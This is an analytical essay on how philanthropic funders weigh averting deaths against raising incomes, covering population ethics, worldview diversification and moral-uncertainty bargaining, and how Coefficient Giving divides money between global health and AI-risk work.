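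GiveWell (2025) publishes the resulting weights, in which one unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Averting a death is worth 84 units for a newborn, 127 for a child aged one to four, 134 for a five-year-old and 86 for a 40-year-old. Deprivationism alone would not rank a newborn so far below a five-year-old. The time-relative account as Plant describes it does not fit these weights either, because it favours adults over young children, while GiveWell puts a one-year-old well above a 40-year-old.

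GiveWell has changed its relative weights for adult and child deaths before. In early 2019, its staff's weights were 85 for an adult's death and 48 for a child's. GiveWell raised both to 100 because IDinsight's respondents valued young children much more highly than adults. The donor survey then resulted in a higher value for children than for adults.

Plant objected mainly to the polling. He wanted the funder to engage with the philosophical arguments, or at least make sure people understood them before asking for their views. GiveWell no longer considers its approach satisfactory, and describes it as a set of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments without a clear rationale. But arguments might not settle the question either. A commenter on the forum complained that the time-relative account stretches the idea of equality, since one could just as easily discount interests by citizenship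 to match nationalist intuitions. Deprivationists have to accept a sharp moment at which someone starts to matter.

To show how much depends on the choice, Plant cited an estimate that he and his colleagues at the Happier Lives Institute made in *Estimating moral weights*. They used life-satisfaction data to compare averting the death of a child under five with doubling one person's consumption for a year. Averting the death was worth 154 times as much on deprivationism and 33 times as much on the time-relative account. These figures differ by a factor of 4.7, although the review says six. The institute called the estimate preliminary, and both figures would change with the neutral point. Even so, a factor of nearly five could easily reverse a choice between malaria nets and cash.

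### Lives saved and births averted

Saving children also reduces births, because parents who lose fewer children tend to have fewer. David Roodman, who reviewed the evidence for GiveWell, estimated that averting two deaths leads to about one fewer birth.

On the total view, the net gain is one lifetime instead of two, so saving lives is about half as valuable as it first appears. On a person-affecting view, the missing birth doesn't matter and the programme keeps its full value. Favaloro and Berger said they had not settled on a view of population ethics. Plant replied that a funder that leaves out the missing births in effect takes the person-affecting view.

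Berger thought Plant had the direction wrong, because Roodman's estimate covers only the first generation. One more child still reaches adulthood and can have children. If each woman raises three children to adulthood, or 1.5 per person in her generation, the extra adult and the next generation add 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 lives, already more than the two that the programme saved. Berger expected this to outweigh Roodman's adjustment within a few decades and perhaps make saving children much more valuable, though he acknowledged that larger populations can have drawbacks.

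This is a good reply on the total view, but it doesn't help a funder that wants to stay neutral. Someone with a person-affecting view would ignore the grandchildren as well as the missing birth. The effects on later generations are also harder to predict, since birth rates and living standards may be quite different in 20 years. On the total view, extra lives are a gain only if they are above the neutral point. Plant answered that if the total view could greatly raise the value of saving lives, then he and Berger agreed that population ethics might matter, and the funder should work out the implications.

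### What a wrong weight costs

Berger answered more broadly that Open Philanthropy cares less about internal consistency than philosophers should. He said it wants to know how its grants would change if a criticism were right, and how much good it is losing in the meantime. He cited a footnote in the framework, according to which a funder that chooses the wrong moral weight typically loses only 2–5% of the good it could do. The footnote concerned whether a year of life in a rich country is worth two log units or six. Its estimate depended on the assumptions that returns diminish meaningfully and that saving lives in rich countries is at least moderately less cost-effective than the alternatives.

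Diminishing returns reduce the loss from misallocating money between causes. A cause's best opportunities get funded first, so the money an underfunded cause misses would have gone to its weaker opportunities.

A simple example, which is not Open Philanthropy's own, shows how much this matters. A funder splits its budget evenly between two causes, but the first is three times as important as the second. If the good done in each cause grows in proportion to spending to the power p, the total is 3a^p + b^p, where a and b are the two shares of the budget. With p = 0.5, the total is about 2.83 for an even split and 3.16 for the best split, which is 90% to 10%.

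| Power p | Best share for the first cause | Good lost by splitting evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 11% |
| 1 (constant returns) | 100% | 33% |

The choice of weight can therefore make a large difference to the grants even when the loss is small. In the first row, the funder should move almost a third of its budget, but it loses only 4% by leaving the money where it is.

Open Philanthropy's 2–5% claim appears to come from a spreadsheet that divides $2.5 billion a year among health and income programmes in rich and poor countries. The spreadsheet uses powers of 0.5 for health in rich countries and 0.625 for everything else. In the two-cause example, 0.625 would mean a loss of 15%. The spreadsheet's losses are smaller, largely because much of the money is allocated the same way under all its sets of weights, with at least $1 billion always going to health in poor countries.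 The expected loss is 2–6% for the sets that the funder gave some probability of being right, or for an average of them. It is 14% for the weights that the funder had just abandoned, and the loss for the worst single combination is 18%.

Plant couldn't work out the spreadsheet's argument, but suspected that it held only for a restricted range of moral views. The figures support his suspicion. In poor countries, averting a DALY is worth between 1 and 2.5 times as much as the spreadsheet's unit of income. Moving the neutral point from 0 to 5 lowers the value of a year lived at a wellbeing level of 4/10 from 4.2 log units to less than zero, and Epicureans think the extra year has no value for the person who lives it.

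Every weight in the spreadsheet is also positive, so it can't show what happens if a programme does harm. Suppose the first cause in the example has a true weight of −1. The funder should spend nothing on it, and an even split achieves nothing, because the harm in one cause cancels out the good in the other. This is true for any value of p, however steeply returns diminish. Berger's confidence that saving lives is almost always good would rule this case out, but it depends on a low neutral point, which the spreadsheet assumes.

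## Dividing money between worldviews, and the case for AI-risk spending

A funder that can't decide how much a longer life is worth can average the answers it finds plausible, or it can give each answer a share of the money. Open Philanthropy used a single set of weights for its work on people alive today, but split its money between that work, farm animals and the long-term future. Plant thinks its reasons for splitting the money also apply within the work on people alive today.

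### The argument for more buckets

His argument has two premises:

1. Open Philanthropy puts significant resources behind each worldview that it finds highly plausible.
2. Several theories of wellbeing, views of death and positions in population ethics are highly plausible, and they favour different grants.

Plant concludes that one framework for all human welfare is too few.

Averaging worldviews and splitting money between them can lead to very different grants. Suppose a funder finds deprivationism and the time-relative account equally plausible, and could double 60 people's consumption for a year for the cost of averting one young child's death. The Happier Lives Institute values averting such a death at 154 doublings under deprivationism and 33 under the time-relative account. The average is about 94, so a funder who averages would spend all the money on saving lives, while one who splits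 would give half to cash transfers because the time-relative account favours them. Plant objects to GiveWell's weights for deaths at different ages partly because they average where worldview diversification calls for a split.

The review discusses three theories of wellbeing, three views of death and two positions in population ethics, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The full number is higher, because philosophers have proposed many objective lists and many population views. But a funder would find some combinations implausible, and some of the others would lead to funding the same charities.

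For practical purposes, Plant suggested dividing the money into four buckets. Each would combine one of two measures of wellbeing (income and health, which the funder uses now, or self-reports) with one of two views of death (deprivationism or the time-relative account). Each bucket's share would match the funder's credence, or degree of belief, in that combination. With 20% credence in the self-report approach and 50% in each view of death, the two self-report buckets would get 10% each and the other two 40% each. The funder could add buckets for Epicureanism and different neutral points, and leave population ethics for later.

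Berger replied that Open Philanthropy used "worldview" to mean Karnofsky's mixture of empirical, moral and methodological beliefs, and "definitely" not a set of philosophical assumptions. It did not aim to cover every view that many philosophers hold. Adding worldviews also makes it harder to optimise, since money can't move freely to the best grant, and has practical drawbacks. He therefore set a much higher bar for adding one than Plant did. But he conceded that the funder had not explained its concept well and that worldview diversification "remains undertheorized". The 2021 framework had also left open the possibility of further division.

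Plant's main candidate for a worldview, the self-report approach, fits Berger's definition. It combines a moral belief (how people feel about their lives matters), an empirical one (people predict their feelings badly) and a methodological one (surveys are better evidence than choices). It also favours a certain kind of giving, as Karnofsky required. Deprivationism and the time-relative account fit less well, because they mostly differ on the size of one number.

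The four-bucket plan has a further problem, because Open Philanthropy wanted buckets to deal with enormous gaps between its worldviews, as with hens and malaria nets. In 2018, Karnofsky thought there was a well over 10% chance that he would come to value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more than a count of today's lives implies. Within human welfare, the gaps are often nearer a factor of five. When gaps are that small, diminishing returns can produce a mixed set of grants, so separate buckets add less.

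The exceptions are views on which a longer life is worth nothing or less than nothing, such as Epicureanism or a high neutral point. Spending based on an average dominated by other views would not follow these, however much returns diminished. Plant's argument is therefore strongest when applied to a bucket for improving lives, regardless of their length. Open Philanthropy could still reject such a bucket by saying that it doesn't find these views highly plausible, and Berger came close to saying so about the neutral point.

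### Poverty or robots

The same choice between averaging and splitting determines how much a funder should spend on AI risk. The review mentions this only in a footnote, but *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), an essay published five days earlier, discusses it at length.

One of its examples, "Poverty or Robots", concerns a donor with 60% credence in a total view and 40% in a person-affecting view. On the total view, the priority is to reduce existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), such as unsafe AI. On the person-affecting view, it is to relieve global poverty. Poverty relief is also good on the total view, but hundreds of times less cost-effective than reducing existential risks.

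Most philosophers who write about moral uncertainty favour maximising expected choiceworthiness. The donor scores each option on both theories, weights the scores by credence, and picks the option with the highest average. Suppose a dollar for poverty relief is worth 1 on either theory, while a dollar for reducing existential risk is worth 300 on the total view and nothing on the person-affecting view. With 60% credence in the total view, existential risk scores 0.6 × 300 = 180 and poverty relief scores 1. With only 1% credence, existential risk still scores 3 times as high. Poverty relief scores higher only if the donor's credence in the total view is below about 0.33%.

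This calculation assumes that a point on one theory equals a point on the other, and there is no agreed way to check that. Open Philanthropy had found the same problem with hens, where the choice of unit reverses the result even though the beliefs stay the same. If a human life has the same value on both views but a hen's life doesn't, even modest credence in hens' importance means most of the money goes to them. If a hen's life has the same value on both views instead, a person is worth an astronomical number of hens on the human-centred view, and nearly all the money goes to people.

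Plant prefers internal bargaining, an idea he took from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt. The donor imagines a representative for each theory, gives each one a share of the money equal to the donor's credence in that theory, and lets them negotiate. In "Poverty or Robots", the representatives have nothing to trade, so each spends their own share. A third method, "my favourite theory", follows whichever theory the donor thinks most likely.

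| Credence in the total view | Share to existential risk: expected choiceworthiness | Share to existential risk: favourite theory | Share to existential risk: internal bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% |

Under internal bargaining, a small credence in longtermism no longer commits the whole budget to it, but anyone with some credence in it should give it a share, which Plant said longtermists might consider "a victory of sorts". Someone who is nearly certain of longtermism should still give it nearly everything.

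The share depends on credence in longtermism, which can be much lower than credence in the total view. A person may be sure that future lives count and still doubt that anyone can predictably affect the distant future. Berger's doubts were largely of this kind. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that Open Philanthropy funds, he said the ethical value of our actions may well lie mostly in the far future, but our ability to reason about and influence it may be very limited. He thought the split at Open Philanthropy had more to do with how to reason under uncertainty than with values. "Poverty or Robots" depends on population ethics, so it leaves out much of what divided Open Philanthropy's two halves.

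### How the bargaining works

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) makes the idea precise. Each theory has a representative who owns a share of the budget equal to the donor's credence in that theory and may spend it without the others' agreement. Representatives make a deal only if each prefers the result to what would happen without one. If they can't agree, each spends their own share.

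One of their examples shows why a deal may be needed. Jane is equally torn between the total view and anti-natalism, on which it is wrong to create people. The total view's representative would fund fertility treatment and the anti-natalist would fund contraception, so half the money would cancel out the other half. Both think malaria nets do some good. If f, c and m are the shares of the budget for fertility, contraception and malaria, the two theories score it as follows:

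- Total view: 10f − 10c + 3m
- Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Without a deal, f and c are each 0.5 and both theories score zero. To choose among possible deals, the paper uses the mathematician John Nash's rule of maximising the product of the two sides' gains. Here the product simplifies to 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is highest when all the money goes to malaria. Each theory then scores 3.

Nash's rule also prevents enormous stakes from giving a worldview more influence. Multiplying all the total view's scores by a trillion would multiply every possible product by a trillion, so the same budget would still be chosen. The donor therefore never has to decide how a point on one theory compares with a point on the other.

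Kaczmarek and colleagues observe that Tuna and Moskovitz already appear to give in this proportional way, but find the funder's rationale somewhat imprecise. For such a funder, the theory mainly justifies an existing practice.

### Objections to bargaining

A rule is called fanatical if it lets a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweigh a modest certain one. Avoiding fanaticism is one of bargaining's main attractions, but fanaticism may be correct. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord point out that expected utility theory, the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, is fanatical too. They argue that if we accept fanaticism there, we should also accept it for moral uncertainty.

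Plant answered with two choices. In the first, you can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. In the second, you can save one life or convert someone to a religion that you think has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and under which a conversion is worth a billion lives. The long shot has an expected value of 1,000 lives in both cases, but he thinks taking it is a mistake only in the second. This comparison doesn't cleanly isolate moral uncertainty, because whether a religion's claims about souls are true is largely a question of fact. The second long shot may seem worse because we distrust the religion's evidence.

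The methods differ in what they risk. In the numerical version of "Poverty or Robots", a 60/40 split loses about 40% of the achievable good if the total view is true, and 60% if the person-affecting view is true. Giving everything to existential risk loses nothing in the first case and everything in the second. Splitting seems a sensible way to limit the risk if the two losses can't be compared. But if they can, and the total view's loss is hundreds of times larger, splitting seems to sacrifice a great deal of good.

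Bargaining also has trouble explaining why anyone should study ethics. Plant imagined a philanthropist with 40% credence in a theory that favours AI safety and 60% in one that favours poverty relief, who expects further study to bring both to 50%. The AI-safety representative would gain a tenth of the budget and the poverty representative would lose it, although Plant's essay reverses the two. Neither would study to find the truth, because each is already certain of its theory. Plant suggested adding undecided representatives, but did not work out what they would want. This gap matters to a foundation that spends money on researching its own worldviews.

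Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raised the further problem that the result can depend on which choices are grouped together. Their example, which Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss, is Jenny, who is equally torn between the total view and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. The first choice matters far more under common-sense morality, and the second matters far more under the total view. If she considers both choices together, each view prevails on the choice that matters more under it, so she lets the two die and funds extinction-risk reduction. If she considers them separately, there is nothing to trade and the theory allows any combination.

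The paper's answer is to group together whatever a person can decide on now. That works for Jenny, and a foundation can likewise negotiate one budget for all its causes. It is less clear how many years that budget should cover. If AI is unusually urgent now, the longtermist side might want more than its share this year in return for less later, which a foundation could not agree to if it bargained over one year at a time.

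### AI risk without longtermism

People who aren't longtermists might also pay to reduce AI risk, though the argument so far has assumed they wouldn't. Karnofsky wrote in 2018 that a large enough cut in catastrophic risk could be worthwhile for the current generation alone. Plant (2023) made a similar point in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review of MacAskill's book defending longtermism. He doubted that merely possible people count and that we can steer the distant future, but he wrote that longtermism was "neither necessary nor sufficient" to make causes such as advanced AI a priority, and that since GPT-4 such AI seemed "a very present concern".

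The framework's own weights give a rough estimate of the reduction in risk this case requires. At a bar of 1,000x, $1 billion has to avert 10 million DALYs. If everyone alive has 40 years left on average, a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would destroy about 320 billion years of life, not counting future generations. Spending $1 billion to prevent it would therefore meet the bar if it cut the probability by about 1 in 32,000, or 0.003 percentage points.

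The figure depends on the answers to the questions Plant raised about malaria nets, including where the neutral point is and whether death is bad at all. It also assumes the catastrophe would come while people now alive still have many years to lose. Anyone who counts only existing people should also subtract whatever those people would lose if safety work delayed useful AI.

Present-day benefits might justify spending on pandemics without justifying the grants that longtermists actually make. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Berger said he thought longtermists tended to make their work sound less exotic than it was. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team, for example, concentrated on pandemics ten or a hundred times worse than COVID-19, and measures that would help only with something like COVID were not its top priority. Berger added that if other funders rushed to prevent ordinary pandemics,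 longtermists would have reason to move further towards the extreme ones.

This objection is weaker for AI if the feared catastrophe would kill everyone within a few decades, because the same safety work would then protect both living and future people. The two views would still disagree about how much to spend. On the total view, a risk reduction far smaller than 1 in 32,000 could justify the same billion dollars, so a longtermist would keep funding less effective safety projects long after someone concerned only with living people had gone back to funding malaria work.

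Bargaining makes such overlap more valuable. Suppose an AI-safety project does 80% as much good per dollar as existential-risk work does on the total view, and 80% as much as poverty relief does on the person-affecting view. If advocates of the two views split the budget 60/40, one side gets 60% of what it would get from controlling the whole budget, and the other gets 40%. If all the money goes to the shared project, both get 80%, so they would agree to fund it even though neither side ranks it first.

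It is hard to know whether any project is that good, because nobody can observe a 0.003-point fall in extinction risk. Someone who distrusts such estimates has the same reason to doubt the present-generation case as the longtermist one. For them, the case for AI-risk spending depends less on population ethics than on how much to trust a calculation based on guesses.

### How the funder divides its money now

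Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, an explainer from late 2025, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive one. They still mix moral and empirical beliefs with strategies for having an impact, as Berger had insisted. But the explainer calls moral philosophy the most compelling reason to diversify, because there may be no common scale for comparing worldviews. The funder therefore generally divides money by how credible it finds each worldview overall, which is close to what Plant recommends.

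Coefficient Giving also lists how to weigh income against life span among the questions without clear or universally accepted answers, but none of the four worldviews is defined by a position on it. The progress worldview, which was not among the three that stood out in 2018, concerns how science and technology compound over time, so it is not the kind of addition Plant asked for.

Within the catastrophic-risk worldview, spending has grown fastest on AI. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $351 million that year, about a third of the total. This was up from $168 million in 2024, and the organisation expects the figure to exceed $1 billion in 2026.

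Coefficient Giving's largest AI-safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

Global health funding is growing on a similar scale. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announces funding that brings the funder's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over 2026–2028. Of this, $1 billion is for 2026, about the same as the AI total expected for that year. In 2018, by contrast, Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of its capital for long-termist work and around 10% for straightforward charity such as GiveWell's picks.

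Coefficient Giving does not derive these amounts from stated credences. It explains the AI increase by the chance that transformative AI will arrive within a few years and by the number of good projects it is finding. Reid explains the GiveWell increase by Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster and by the expectation that lives will cost more to save once other donors arrive. Bargaining could allow for such reasons, since a bargain between worldviews could move money to the years when it does the most good. But Coefficient Giving says only that it still faces some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews", and does not explain how it settles them.

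Of the new money for GiveWell, $2 billion is for malaria, which killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024. About 95% of those deaths were in Africa, and three-quarters of the African deaths were of children under five. Deprivationism and the time-relative account differ greatly on how bad deaths at that age are.
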